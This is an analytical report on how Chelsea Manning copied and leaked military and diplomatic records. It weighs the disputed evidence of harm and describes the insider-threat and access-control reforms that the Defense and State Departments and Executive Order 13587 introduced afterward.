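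Monitoring looks less promising for this copy. The network already recorded how much data moved between Manning's laptops and the CIDNE server in Florida. The heaviest day seems to have been 1 January 2010, at 201 megabytes, about the size of a short video. If an alarm had gone off, she could have said that the disc was a back-up, and her supervisors would probably have believed her. An alert for an Iraq analyst exporting every report from Afghanistan would have been harder to explain away, though someone would have had to check for it. The counterintelligence center that wrote the report on WikiLeaks logged every view of its web version, mainly to learn which of its products were popular. A web developer there checked who had opened this one in March 2010, after the center learned that the report had leaked.

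Taking the disc out of the room was the first thing Manning did that an honest analyst had no reason to do, since Lim said nobody could remove one for personal use. A sign-out sheet or a weekly count would not have caught someone who pocketed a disc and returned it the next shift. Random searches at the door would have given the unit some chance of catching her. Encrypting the discs so that only the section's laptops could read them might have worked better, because analysts could still have used the back-up but she could not have opened the copy in her quarters. The section would then have needed an exception for the discs it gave to Iraqi forces, with a second person approving each one. The Defense Department later took the blunter step of restricting all copying of data to discs.

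Suspending Manning's access after the table incident would have prevented the most, since it would have come before the leaks of both the war logs and the cables. It would also have taken an analyst away from a busy section because of evidence that had little to do with leaking. A reasonable compromise would have been to move her temporarily to other work while someone qualified reviewed her case. Her superiors did move her to a supply job in May 2010, after she punched Showman in the face, but by then WikiLeaks had had the war logs for three months.

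## The diplomatic cables: an automated download and the dispute over harm

Manning told the court that she started using Net-Centric Diplomacy (NCD), the State Department's cable database, because of an email an officer sent her whole section in late December 2009, around the time she began exporting the war logs. The email included a link to the database and instructions for the section to look at the cables and use them in its work. She read virtually every cable about Iraq, then began opening others that caught her interest.

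People in WikiLeaks's online chat room kept bringing up Icesave, a dispute over who should repay British and Dutch savers after an Icelandic bank failed. Manning searched NCD for it in January and found nothing. On 14 February she found a two-page cable from Reykjavik about the dispute and decided that two larger countries were bullying Iceland. She copied the cable to a disc the next day and sent it to WikiLeaks, which published it within hours.

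That gave the government an early chance to catch her. Few people in a brigade near Baghdad had any reason to read about Icelandic banking. If investigators had checked the State Department's firewall logs to see who had opened that cable, they might have traced it to her about six weeks before she began copying the whole database.

### From Guantánamo to the cables

In early March, officers asked Manning to look into 15 people whom the Iraqi federal police had detained for printing "anti-Iraqi literature". An interpreter told her the text was a scholarly critique of corruption in the prime minister's cabinet. By Manning's account, officers then told her to drop the matter and help the police find more print shops. She sent the material to WikiLeaks, which chose not to publish it.

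Manning wondered whether the detainees might end up in American custody at Guantánamo Bay. This reminded her of the detainee assessment briefs, a set of memos she had seen the year before, which each give background on one prisoner there. She thought they had little intelligence value. On 7 March she asked her contact at WikiLeaks whether they were of any use, and he said they could add to the historical record and might help the prisoners' lawyers.

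She downloaded the briefs that day, more than 700 of them, with a free program called Wget. Wget takes a list of web addresses, requests each one in turn, and saves the response. Manning had brought the program in on a disc, as she had her compression software. She uploaded the briefs to WikiLeaks on 8 March.

Manning told the court that the cables were the only documents she released without being "absolutely certain" that they couldn't harm the United States. She read the State Department's public guidance on captions and reasoned that the SIPDIS caption marked cables for wide distribution. She also believed that the vast majority weren't classified. By WikiLeaks's count, 133,887 of the 251,287 cables were unclassified, a slim majority. Officials had marked the other 117,000 or so Confidential or Secret.

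On 28 March she started Wget on NCD and let it run in the background while she did her daily tasks. The download finished on 9 April. The next day she took the cables to her quarters on a disc, sorted and compressed them, and uploaded them. On 3 May she ran the program again to collect the cables from March and April, but the file became corrupted, and she lost her place in the workroom before she could make another copy.

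### Thirteen cables a minute

Collecting 251,287 cables in 13 days averages about 19,300 a day, or 13 a minute around the clock. If the program ran only during Manning's twelve-hour shifts, the average was about 27 a minute. An analyst who spent two minutes on each cable would need almost two years of such shifts, without a day off, to read them all.

Network traffic records made the automation obvious. David Shaver, the Army investigator, found more than 149,000 connections to a server in a single day, Courthouse News reported. That is about 100 a minute. When the judge asked whether anyone could make so many without software, Shaver said that someone "really dedicated" might, but would be "clicking a lot." Fetching one document can require several connections, so the count doesn't show how many cables Manning took that day.

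Prosecutors said Manning had hacked into servers, but Gerald Mundy, the State Department manager who analyzed the firewall logs, found no evidence that she had used any tool to defeat the firewall. She did not need one, because any SIPRNet user could get cables from NCD by requesting them. Her lawyers argued that Wget was a common program and that her access had been unrestricted. The judge still convicted her of exceeding her authorized access to the cables.

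All this evidence was collected after the downloads. NCD could not detect unauthorized downloads of cables, according to FCW's *WikiLeaks source exploited security flaw* (2010), which relied on Warrick's reporting. Teresa Takai, the Defense Department's chief information officer, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that internal studies had found the department had only a "limited capability" to detect unusual behavior on classified networks and needed to define more clearly who was responsible for dealing with insiders.

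Senator Susan Collins found this hard to accept. She said at the same hearing that her credit card company could detect odd charges on her account almost instantly, while the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads. Credit card companies have had decades of fraud to learn from, but catching Wget would have required a far less sophisticated system. An alert for any user who opened more than 1,000 cables in a day would have gone off within two hours of the start, though someone would have had to be there to read it.

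### How the Army found out

In late May 2010, Manning described the leaks in online chats with Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had never met. Lamo reported her to the authorities, which led the Army to arrest her about seven weeks after she had uploaded the cables.

By then WikiLeaks had published several things she had sent, including the Icelandic cable in February and the Army's counterintelligence report on WikiLeaks in March. On 5 April, while Wget was still collecting cables, it released a video of an American helicopter crew killing people, including two Reuters employees, in Baghdad in 2007. Manning's section had its own copy of the video on a shared drive, and its analysts had been discussing it in February.

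One of Manning's supervisors thought the published video was a fake. On 25 April Manning emailed the supervisor links to the published video and the military's copy so she could compare them. Other people in the military had the video too, so the match didn't prove that the leak had come from this section, but it was a good reason to check what had been taken out of the room. Manning kept her access for another 13 days, then lost it for punching a colleague.

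### Which checks could have stopped her

A clearance check could not have stopped Manning, because she was cleared for everything she took, though her job required access to much less. She needed the cables on Iraq and could probably have justified reading those on its neighbors, but none of her assignments involved Icelandic banks or Guantánamo. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, acknowledged the problem on 30 November in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD News Briefing with Secretary Gates and Adm. Mullen from the Pentagon* (2010), saying that access "went too wide" and that a young officer at a forward post in Afghanistan had no reason to get cables about nuclear arms talks with Russia.

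A strict need-to-know rule would therefore have protected most of the cables. But someone would have had to decide which cables each user needed, which both departments had avoided doing. The email to Manning's section also shows how easily a unit could have asked for more than it needed.

The volume of the copying was the easiest thing to check, because it took no judgment about what anyone's job required. An analyst might well use a full table of past attacks, but nobody would use a quarter of a million cables in 13 days. NCD could have limited each user to 500 cables a day, which is more than anyone could read in a shift. Under that limit, Manning could have taken about 21,000 cables, or 8 percent of the total, between 28 March and 8 May, when she left the workroom.

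Under a limit like that, someone studying trends across the whole collection would need an exception approved by a supervisor. A determined insider might also get around the limit by spreading the copying across other people's accounts. The 2017 *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant*, by an FBI agent named Brown, accused WikiLeaks's head, Julian Assange, of conspiring with Manning to gain unauthorized access to a computer. Prosecutors said the plan was to crack a password so that she could log on under a different name. Her own account was enough to download the cables, but a second one would have been much more useful to her under a daily limit.

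Finally, Manning carried the cables out of the building on a disc, as she had the war logs. By her account, this was at least the seventh time since January that she had taken material out of the workroom on a disc. If searches at the door had caught just one smuggled disc in ten, they would have had about an even chance of stopping her by then.

### The people named in the war logs

The dispute over harm began within days of the first release, before anyone could know much about its effects. In July 2010 Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Assange might have "the blood of some young soldier" or an Afghan family on his hands. Most official statements since then have been about expected harm, and there is less evidence of identifiable harm.

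The most serious fear was for Afghans named in the war logs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Gates wrote to the Senate in August 2010 that the Defense Department's review hadn't found any sensitive intelligence sources and methods compromised. He added that the documents did name Afghans who had cooperated, and that he took the Taliban's threats against them seriously. The Federation pointed out that professional sources had escaped exposure because their identities are normally kept in compartmented records, and the war logs were ordinary Secret documents. Compartmentation didn't protect villagers who had talked to patrols.

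Robert Carr, a retired brigadier general who had led the task force Gates set up to review the leaks, testified at Manning's sentencing hearing in the summer of 2013. According to Salon (2013), Carr first told the judge that he knew of one Afghan killed because of the logs, and that the Taliban had publicly claimed the killing. Under cross-examination he conceded that the man's name wasn't in the logs WikiLeaks had published. Courthouse News reported that the judge ruled the Taliban's claim inadmissible as hearsay. According to HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names*, Carr also knew of no source in Iraq who had died because the logs named them.

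No such death had come to light in three years, even though the prosecution would have gained a lot from one. When Assange pleaded guilty to a conspiracy charge in 2024, the judge observed that the government had still identified no personal victim. This is decent evidence that the leaks didn't lead to many killings, but it can't rule out a few, because insurgents who murder a suspected informant don't always say what made them suspect him.

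The military may also have prevented some deaths. Kevin Donegan, a Navy rear admiral, testified that commanders had set out to notify the Afghans who were named, and in some cases whole villages. Courthouse News reported that the order went out in 2010 and that the final report on the effort didn't arrive until May 2011. Donegan said the number of names was "significant" but classified. The leak made the military spend time and take risks on those visits, whether or not the Taliban would have acted on the names.

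Carr also said the leaks had revealed tactics, strained relations with some allies and led some Afghans to stop cooperating, according to Reason's *Retired General at Manning Trial*. He told the court that the disclosures "affected our ability to do our mission" and endangered ground troops (Los Angeles Times' *Manning’s disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (2013)). If Afghans stopped talking to American soldiers because of the logs, the leaks caused actual harm, but neither account gives the number who stopped or explains how Carr knew the reason.

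### What the military's reviews predicted

Carr's task force finished its main report on 15 June 2011. BuzzFeed News sued for the 107-page report and obtained it in 2017, but more than half of the text was blacked out. More than 20 agencies had reviewed line by line over 740,000 pages that WikiLeaks had or might have. The task force expected no "significant impact" on American operations from the Afghan documents, though it warned of potential "serious damage" to intelligence sources, informants and the Afghan population. It had high confidence that the Iraq documents would have no direct personal impact on current or former American leaders in Iraq.

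BuzzFeed News concluded from this that the leaks hadn't caused any real harm to American interests. That goes beyond the passages it quoted, because the finding about Iraq concerns American leaders and leaves out the Iraqis who had helped them. A later BuzzFeed News story, *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports*, quoted the same task force's view that the lives of cooperating Afghans, Iraqis and others "have been placed at increased risk".

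Manning's lawyers, by contrast, said the task force had found that all the leaked information was dated, low-level opinion or already commonly understood, according to O'Brien's *Damage Assessments*. They had an obvious interest in reading it that way. They also weren't allowed to read the June 2011 report, according to BuzzFeed News, although prosecutors cited parts of it.

The most detailed forecast came from the Joint IED Defeat Organization, a military body that countered roadside bombs. Files released by the Defense Intelligence Agency (2011) include its study of 111,000 leaked reports about bombs in Iraq. Analysts read 1,890 of the reports and used software to sort the rest. They judged that about 40 percent revealed sensitive information, and that about 13 percent of the total did so seriously, by hinting at how the coalition gathered intelligence or what it knew about the insurgents'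 connections.

The analysts then predicted that insurgents would change their tactics, good bomb-making methods would spread between theaters of war, and releasing local names would lead to more intimidation or assassination. These predictions are plausible, and 14,000 seriously revealing reports is a lot, but the analysts were grading what an insurgent could learn from the reports. The study came out 11 weeks after WikiLeaks published the Iraq logs, and its findings include no example of a group that had changed its methods because of the logs.

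Cyber Command, which defends the military's networks, made a similar forecast about the cables. Its analysts found that some cables revealed which malware and internet addresses the United States had linked to particular foreign hackers. They expected the hackers to switch to new malware and addresses, making their activity harder to track. The National Security Archive's *FOIA Release Reveals Fusion Cell Assessment of 2010 WikiLeaks Impact* (2020) took this to mean that the hackers had actually gained a temporary advantage. They may well have, since hackers can easily change servers. But Cyber Command was only predicting their response, and the censored version of its assessment doesn't identify them.

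Other agencies seem to have suffered little damage. The CIA set up a WikiLeaks Task Force, but Miller (2010) reported in *CIA launches task force to assess impact of U.S. cables' exposure* that only a handful of the agency's files had surfaced. An Australian inquiry into the Afghan logs found mostly tactical-level reports, according to Scoop's *Outcomes Of Wikileaks Investigation*.

### Harm to diplomacy

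At the November 2010 briefing, Gates called talk of a "meltdown" in foreign policy overwrought. He said governments deal with the United States because it's in their interest, not because they think it can keep secrets. He called the leaks embarrassing and awkward but their consequences "fairly modest". People who think the harm was exaggerated have quoted him ever since. But Gates was speaking two days after WikiLeaks began releasing the cables, so his remark was also a forecast. It is more credible because he had warned of harm from the release of the Afghan names, and because he had seen earlier fears prove unfounded. He recalled that in the 1970s many people had thought foreign spy services would stop sharing secrets if Congress could see them.

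The State Department had more time to assess the harm but did surprisingly little. Under Secretary Patrick Kennedy testified in August 2013 that State had drafted a damage assessment in 2011 but never finished it. He explained that "the damage continues to roll on", according to PBS's *Just How Damaging Were Manning’s WikiLeaks?* (2013). That is a poor reason to leave an assessment unfinished, since State could have updated it from time to time.

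Kennedy's main claim was that the leaks had a chilling effect, with some foreign officials, business leaders, educators and journalists still reluctant to speak freely to American diplomats (Dishneau, 2013, *Witness*). When the judge asked how widespread this was, Kennedy said that a "relatively small number" of people had expressed such reluctance. He added that nobody can know what someone is choosing not to tell them. That is true, but he could have made the same argument if the leaks had changed almost nothing.

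Defense Intelligence Agency files record that in December 2010 Belgium's foreign minister said a counterpart had refused to answer a question for fear of reading about it on the internet. Senator Joseph Lieberman told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that foreign leaders often told visiting members of Congress, half in jest, that they hoped the conversation wouldn't end up on WikiLeaks. Remarks like these make it likely that some people held back, but it is much harder to say how much or for how long.

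The leaked cables most clearly harmed people who had confided in embassies. Michael Kozak, a State Department official, led a group that looked for people the cables had endangered. The group helped some of them relocate, according to *US says Manning leak hurt human rights work*, but Kozak gave the number only in closed session. Having to relocate is a serious loss for a dissident, even if nobody ever attacks her. Kozak thought the greatest damage to the department's human rights work was that activists could no longer be sure that what they said would stay confidential.

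### The unredacted release

At first WikiLeaks and its newspaper partners released the cables slowly and removed many names. Courthouse News reported that the State Department had turned down an offer from WikiLeaks to withhold passages that might harm national security. By the start of August 2011 WikiLeaks had published about 20,000 cables. It published another 133,887 in the last week of that month, saying it wanted readers around the world to search them for stories its partners had missed.

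A few days later the whole collection was public. An encrypted copy had been circulating online, and a book by two Guardian journalists had printed the password that February. WikiLeaks blamed the newspaper, which replied that WikiLeaks had described the password as temporary. After others began unlocking the file, WikiLeaks published all 251,287 cables without redactions in early September.

Manning had been in custody for over a year when the names came out, and she had no say in any of this. She had chosen the recipient, but the eventual harm also depended on how well several organizations protected a file and a password. The official reviews were mostly finished before the names came out. The Defense task force reported in June 2011, and the State Department team fixing security weaknesses had finished most of its work by July. The task force had read the documents in full, so it could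 judge their contents, but it couldn't have seen what followed the release of the names.

### What the public gained

The Iraq war logs revealed a June 2004 order barring coalition troops from investigating abuse of Iraqis by Iraqi forces. Hundreds of reports of killing, torture and rape went uninvestigated, according to Democracy Now! (2010). The Defense task force confirmed that the war logs described previously undisclosed civilian casualties. It listed this among the dangers of the leak, because the press or an enemy could use the information to weaken support for the wars. The same reports were the leak's main benefit to voters trying to judge those wars.

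Gates disagreed that the public had learned much, saying at a briefing on 29 July 2010 that the problems in the Afghan logs had been well known in and out of government for some time (U.S. Department of Defense transcript). That was probably true of the broad picture, such as the war going badly, but it was much less true of individual deaths. Iraq Body Count, which tallies civilian deaths, estimated that the Iraq logs recorded about 15,000 it hadn't known of.

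Press reports on the Guantánamo briefs found that the United States had held more than 150 innocent Afghans and Pakistanis for years without charge. The cables are harder to sum up. In its August 2011 statement, WikiLeaks listed stories about corruption, nuclear safety in China and risky construction projects. Journalists also kept using the cables for background. When a seized Iranian arms shipment exploded in Cyprus in July 2011, for example, they went back to cables about the seizure. Supporters credit cables about the Tunisian president's family with helping to start the Tunisian uprising, though Tunisians already had many reasons to revolt.

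Some of these benefits required a bulk leak. Nobody could have counted the unrecorded deaths in Iraq from a dozen chosen reports. The case for taking all the cables is weaker, because most of the stories relied on a small number of them, and the other cables still exposed people who had talked to diplomats. Manning couldn't have weighed the benefit against the harm for most of what she sent. Even if she had spent every shift since December reading cables, at two minutes each, she would have read only about an eighth of them.

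## What the Defense and State Departments changed from 2010 to 2013

The Defense Department did not order a review of how Manning had got the files out until 12 August 2010, more than two months after her arrest. By then WikiLeaks had published the Afghan war logs. A 2011 post on the national security blog emptywheel, *One Year After Collateral Murder Release*, complained that Manning had described the copying in chats with Adrian Lamo that had been public for two months by the time of the order.

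Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, commissioned two studies. The under secretary for intelligence led one on the department's security policy, and the Joint Staff led one on how units in the field handled classified material. Takai and Ferguson listed four of the studies' findings. Units in the field relied too heavily on removable media. The department hadn't clearly defined who should detect and deal with insider threats. Its processes for reporting security incidents needed improvement, and it had little ability to detect unusual behavior on its classified networks.

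The first and last findings led to technical repairs. The middle two were about people. Ferguson told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that supervisors hadn't had enough training to recognize a worrying pattern of behavior. Some who did recognize one were afraid to act because it might reflect badly on them. The Defense Department began rewriting its training and merged five security policies into one so that soldiers could find the rules in one place.

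Better training on warning signs might have led someone to suspend Manning's access after the table incident, but it would not have fixed the shortage of analysts that led her superiors to keep her at work.

### The ban on writing to discs

Manning carried the files out on discs, so the Defense Department dealt with discs first. Gates had Central Command disable CD and DVD writing in September 2010 and then extended the order everywhere, according to the department's transcript of his November 2010 briefing. The department had also announced a ban on removable media in 2008, after malware got into its systems. Ferguson said thumb drives had been shut off for some time, but Manning's laptops could still burn discs.

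Cyber Command issued the wider order on 27 November, the day before the first cables came out. The U.S. Army Information Technology Agency's *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (2010) explained it to users at the Pentagon. The order required every organization to immediately disable writing to discs, memory cards, tapes, flash memory and removable hard drives on all its SIPRNet machines. The agency did so on its own machines on 8 December. It also acknowledged in the notice that unauthorized transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks, so lax practices were not limited to Manning's section.

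The department preferred to enforce the ban with the Host Based Security System (HBSS), the security software it had been installing on workstations since 2008. The part of HBSS that controls attached devices can block writing to a disc, and it reports every blocked attempt to a central monitor. On a machine where writing is allowed, it reports each write as it happens. Where HBSS wasn't yet running, technicians removed the disc-burning software, took out the drives, or blocked external devices in the computer's settings.

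By March 2011 the department had disabled writing on all but about 12 percent of its SIPRNet machines. Most of the exceptions were in war zones. Takai and Ferguson called them "few", but there were about 50,000 or 60,000 if SIPRNet had roughly one computer per user. The department left writing enabled on these machines because troops still had to move data to allied forces' networks and to weapons systems, which SIPRNet didn't reach.

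The Army agency granted exemptions that restored writing only for a named person on a named machine, after an official had approved the mission that required it. Elsewhere the department set up kiosks. *Wikileaks* (Whitman, 2010), a statement by a Pentagon spokesman, described them as central, supervised places where people had to go to move data off the classified network. Two people had to take part in each transfer. A soldier who wanted to give a file to the Iraqi police would copy it at a kiosk with a second person present, and HBSS would record the write.

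Ferguson assured Senator Joseph Lieberman that troops could move data this way as quickly and flexibly as before, but he gave no measurements. If he was right, the department had gained very little by taking the risk of letting everyone in the war zones burn discs.

The ban would have blocked Manning's route from her own laptop. But her section regularly gave discs to Iraqi forces, so it would have had a good claim to an exempt machine. In that case, much would have depended on the second person, and neither Whitman nor the Defense witnesses explained whether that person had to look at the files or only confirm that someone had authorized the transfer. A colleague who trusted Manning might well have approved a back-up of the Iraq reports, because analysts routinely made them. That colleague seems much less likely to have approved copying the whole cable database or the Guantánamo briefs.

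Whitman called the ban a "temporary technical solution". It was the cheapest and fastest of the repairs, and probably would have done the most to stop Manning's leak. But it did not limit what users could read, and its list of banned media did not include paper.

### Monitoring the machines

HBSS was on about 60 percent of SIPRNet by late November 2010, mostly in the United States, and Takai and Ferguson planned to finish installing it in June 2011. The disc ban made its reports more useful. Before the ban, when everyone in a workroom burned discs, a report that Manning had burned one would not have stood out. Once most machines could no longer write discs, a monitor had reason to follow up on any attempt.

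Gates also wanted software that could spot odd behavior by users. The department's main candidate was the Audit Extraction Module, which the National Security Agency had developed. The module searches the logs that computers already keep of their users' activity for signs of misconduct, and reports what it finds to the people who run the network. It could run inside HBSS, which made it fairly cheap, and the department planned to test it in the summer of 2011.

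Whether the monitoring system would have caught Manning depends on which events the operators set it to detect, and the witnesses didn't list any. An alert for unusual numbers of connections would probably have caught the cable download, but the export of the war logs looked more like ordinary work.

Takai and Ferguson said the commercial products that some intelligence agencies used could do much more than the module, but were expensive to run even on small, uniform networks. SIPRNet was large and varied. The Army was preparing to test one of these products on parts of its intelligence networks to learn its cost and usefulness.

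After the hearing, the Defense Department sounded more confident in its written answers, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published. Takai and Ferguson wrote that Cyber Command and its parent command were monitoring SIPRNet and could now report "certain anomalous behaviors", and that merely knowing about the monitoring would deter people. Corin Stone, who oversaw information sharing for the Director of National Intelligence, said the FBI and CIA had robust programs that could flag excessive downloads to varying degrees, while several other intelligence agencies were still developing theirs and others lagged behind.

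The claim about deterrence is plausible. According to emptywheel, Manning had told Lamo that nobody was monitoring activity on the networks in Iraq. Someone who believes that has less to fear than someone who expects a call about her first large download. But an alert only helps if someone reads it and a commander is willing to act on it. The insider threat programs that Executive Order 13587 required from October 2011 were meant to ensure both.

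### Half a million smart cards

Takai and Ferguson wanted SIPRNet websites to identify each visitor instead of relying on passwords. The department would give each user a smart card with a chip holding a secret cryptographic key. The user would put the card into a reader and enter a PIN, and the card would then prove the user's identity to any site that required it. This system is called public key infrastructure, or PKI. The military already used it on its unclassified network, so for years it had identified people more reliably there than on the classified SIPRNet.

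The Defense Department was planning to test smart cards on SIPRNet before the leak. The Department of the Navy's *DON Current and Future PKI and PKE Activities* describes a pilot planned for spring 2010, when Manning was downloading the cables. In response to the leak, the Defense Department expanded the pilot into a program with deadlines. It planned to issue 500,000 cards, with readers and software, by the end of 2012, and to require the cards on all SIPRNet web servers by the middle of 2013 and on other systems later.

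In its report for 2012, the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) found that the military services and agencies had received more than 530,000 cards but had issued only about 78,300 by mid-October, 16 percent of the target. To meet the deadline eleven weeks later, they would have had to issue about 38,000 cards a week. The technology was sound, and the main difficulty was registering half a million people, many of them on ships or at remote bases, and getting a working card to each one. DOT&E concluded that there had been "only nominal improvements" in SIPRNet's overall security.

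A year later, card coverage had improved but was still incomplete. DOT&E reported in 2013 that the department had met its directive for the "initial target population", but it gave neither the size of that group nor the date. Some contractors, some intelligence personnel and some people supporting operations in the field still had no card. The gap among intelligence personnel was notable because Manning had been an intelligence analyst. Users also reported that as many as 15 percent of cards failed. The 2013 assessment doesn't give the number of web servers that required a card, so it doesn't show whether the department met its deadline for them. That deadline mattered more, because a card adds little protection if anyone can open a page without one.

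Keeping track of the cards took much longer. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Accountability of Public Key Infrastructure Tokens* (2023) examined about 143,000 cards in the manufacturer's vault that officials couldn't match to an owner. Blank cards can't give anyone access, so the problem was mainly about $1.4 million in wasted money. The auditors also checked 107 users and found no problem with how they kept their cards. The program did eventually work, since by then the department had relied on the cards to control access to SIPRNet for over ten years.

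Cards alone wouldn't have stopped Manning, because she downloaded the files under her own account. They would have made it much harder for her to log on as someone else, which prosecutors later said she and Julian Assange had planned. They would also have given investigators a person's name for each request, whereas the logs at her trial mostly identified computers.

### Access by role

The cards were also supposed to support a more ambitious system, in which a website would identify each user, look up that person's job and use it to determine what to show. Takai and Ferguson's example was a Central Command intelligence analyst, who could open a suitable page without first arranging an account or password. The system could therefore widen access for people with a good reason as well as narrow it for everyone else.

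This would also have ended the standoff between the two departments over who should restrict the cables. Defense would label the people, State would label the cables, and software would compare the labels. The software would reject, for example, an Iraq analyst's request for a cable about Icelandic banks.

Someone has to create those labels, however, and Takai and Ferguson warned that it would be difficult to categorize the many roles on SIPRNet and decide what each should see. The more serious problem is that, as they said, a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data," and that was Manning's job. A role for Iraq analysts would have kept her from seeing most of the cables and perhaps the Afghan war logs, but she would still have had access to nearly 400,000 reports from Iraq.

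Different agencies would also have to use compatible labels. Kshemendra Paul, who managed the government-wide sharing program, told the senators that federal agencies had at least five frameworks for managing identities. He said the frameworks were similar but needed attention to keep them from diverging.

The officials set no deadline for any of this. Takai said connecting roles to information would take more time after the cards went out. In 2013 DOT&E found that the program had delayed its group and role-based certificates, which would have let a card identify its holder as, for example, a system administrator. Providing those certificates was a much simpler job than deciding what every analyst in the military should read. Of the changes, narrower access best addressed Gates's complaint about the cables, but it progressed the most slowly.

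### State withdraws the cables

The State Department restricted access in a day, though far more crudely than the role-based system was supposed to over several years. According to Time's *State Pulls the Plug On SIPRNet*, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton warned the White House about the coming release in late November 2010, and the White House asked how State would correct the problem. State's Patrick Kennedy proposed cutting off SIPRNet, and the White House agreed.

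SIPRNet users lost access to the Net-Centric Diplomacy (NCD) database and State's classified websites. The White House's *U.S. Government Mitigation Efforts in Light of the Recent Unlawful Disclosure* (2010) says that State kept existing access for users of JWICS, the Top Secret network, and suspended everyone else's, though people often describe the change as moving the database to JWICS. The Associated Press' *US severs access to diplomatic files* reported that the change dramatically reduced how many officials could see the cables. A State spokesman called the cut temporary, but Kennedy told the senators in March that it was still in force.

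State could have acted much sooner. In *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (2011), Kennedy told senators that by August 2010 the department believed WikiLeaks might release cables. It told its ambassadors to review what was in the NCD database, but left the database open to all of SIPRNet for about three more months. The delay didn't affect what Manning had already taken, but it left the same opportunity open to anyone else on SIPRNet who had read about her.

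If State had cut SIPRNet users' access to the cables a year earlier, Manning could not have downloaded them from that network with Wget. She might still have obtained them through JWICS, which she could use as an intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance. The change mainly kept the cables from the hundreds of thousands of SIPRNet users who had no access to JWICS.

The State Department also tightened its own network. It reaffirmed its policy of using "thin clients", terminals without removable media that rely on a central server, and continued installing a tool to detect anomalies, which staff would then examine. These were sensible precautions against leaks by diplomats, but they wouldn't have affected Manning, who never used a State Department computer.

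### Search first, then ask

The cut left Defense users with the problem NCD had been built to solve. Kennedy said State was considering a possible solution, a website where cleared people from any agency could search the cables by keyword. The results would show each cable's subject line and similar details, but the site wouldn't hold the text. To read a cable, a user would request it through her own agency's distribution system, and the agency would decide whether she should have it.

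This approach is close to what the 9/11 Commission had recommended in 2004, before the government built a simpler, riskier system. This approach would have prevented Manning from downloading the cables in bulk. Manning could still have used Wget to collect every subject line, some of which would have been embarrassing, but would have had to request the cables themselves.

The design has weaknesses. A subject line can itself reveal a secret, for example by naming someone who talked to an embassy. Vaguer subject lines would prevent this but make cables harder to find. If the search covers only subject lines, it will also miss a cable that mentions a suspect only in its body, which is the kind of connection the 9/11 Commission worried about missing. Staff who need a cable overnight would also need someone on duty to approve the request. Kennedy presented the website as one option State was exploring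 and gave no date for it.

### How far to narrow access

Both senators who had written the 2004 reform law worried that agencies would go back to hoarding intelligence. Lieberman said that critics of sharing were "putting an axe to a problem that requires a scalpel". Susan Collins thought the leak's damage could double if agencies began treating intelligence as their own property again. They had some reason to worry, because The Washington Times (2010) had reported growing criticism from both parties of the sharing that followed the 2001 attacks, and James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had predicted a "very chilling effect" on sharing.

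The most developed case against cutting back on information sharing came from the Markle Task Force, a group of former security officials, technology executives and civil liberties advocates whose ideas had influenced the 2004 law. According to Markle's summary of its testimony for the March hearing, the task force wanted the government to keep sharing and build better controls. In October, Baird Budinger and Smith (2011) told the same senators in *Ten Years After 9/11* that failing to share was at least as dangerous as the leaks that sharing might cause.

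They wanted two main controls. The first was an "authorized use" standard. An analyst could search an index, like a library's card catalogue, that listed who, what, where and when, but she would get the underlying material only after showing that her role, her mission and a stated purpose justified it. The second was an audit log that nobody could alter, combined with active monitoring for changes in people's behavior.

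A log records what someone took and may deter a user who expects someone to read it, but it can't recover files already given to WikiLeaks. Authorized use withholds the text until the user gives a reason. Under that standard Manning would have had no right to most of the cables, so the Task Force's proposal was much stricter than its language about sharing suggests. Baird Budinger and Smith also conceded that the government should have had such controls before it opened the cables to a wide community.

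They supported the case for sharing with three successes: the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the arrest of Najibullah Zazi before he could bomb the New York subway, and the capture of Faisal Shahzad, who had left a car bomb in Times Square. In the first two, teams from several agencies pooled what they knew. In the third, officials quickly put Shahzad's name on a watch list and sent it to the airlines. These cases are good arguments for getting information to the people working on a case, but they don't show that half a million people should be able to browse it. By their account, several agencies already had the key information before the failed Christmas Day bombing in 2009, but it was buried among hundreds of leads that looked more dangerous. Wider access wouldn't have made it much easier to find.

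In the memo *WikiLeaks*, the White House budget director told every agency that handled classified information to check that users didn't have "broader access than is necessary to do their jobs effectively" (Lew, 2010). Collins proposed that people should need a supervisor's approval for information outside their responsibilities. But at the end of the hearing, she warned that defining roles too tightly would shut out analysts who needed the information.

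By 2011, Collins, Kennedy and the Task Force all supported some version of letting people see that a document exists but requiring them to justify reading it. They differed mostly over who should approve the request. A supervisor knows the analyst but may be too busy or too trusting, as Manning's supervisors were. The agency that wrote the document knows how sensitive it is but has a strong incentive to refuse. Software can decide instantly if someone has already labeled the documents.

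There was also a little evidence about the harm done by the bluntest option, taking the cables off SIPRNet. Lieberman asked the witnesses whether, apart from that removal, the leak had directly reduced sharing in any specific area. Stone named only a change in culture, with people more concerned about whether others would protect what they shared. Paul said his state and local partners feared a chilling effect but were still sharing well. The witnesses were defending their own agencies, and SIPRNet users had been without the cables for less than four months. Still, neither Defense witness asked for the database to be restored, even though Defense had originally requested it.

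## Executive Order 13587 and the insider threat programs

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011, about ten months after the State Department took its cables off SIPRNet. The disc ban and smart cards were Defense Department measures, but the order covered every agency that ran or used a classified computer network, and all users of those networks, including contractors.

The White House's *Executive Order 13587* (2011) begins with two aims. Classified information must be "shared immediately with authorized users around the world", and agencies need "sophisticated and vigilant means" of sharing it securely. The order makes each agency primarily responsible for both, but gives no guidance on which should take priority when they conflict.

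Each agency head had to name a senior official to oversee sharing and security, set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and report every year on how well the agency was complying. The order also created several bodies to oversee this work:

- A steering committee, led by the White House budget office and the National Security Staff, set goals for the whole government and reported to the president each year.
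- A Classified Information Sharing and Safeguarding Office gave the committee full-time staff. It sat within Kshemendra Paul's information-sharing office.
- The secretary of defense and the director of the National Security Agency jointly became the "Executive Agent", which developed technical security standards and checked whether agencies followed them.
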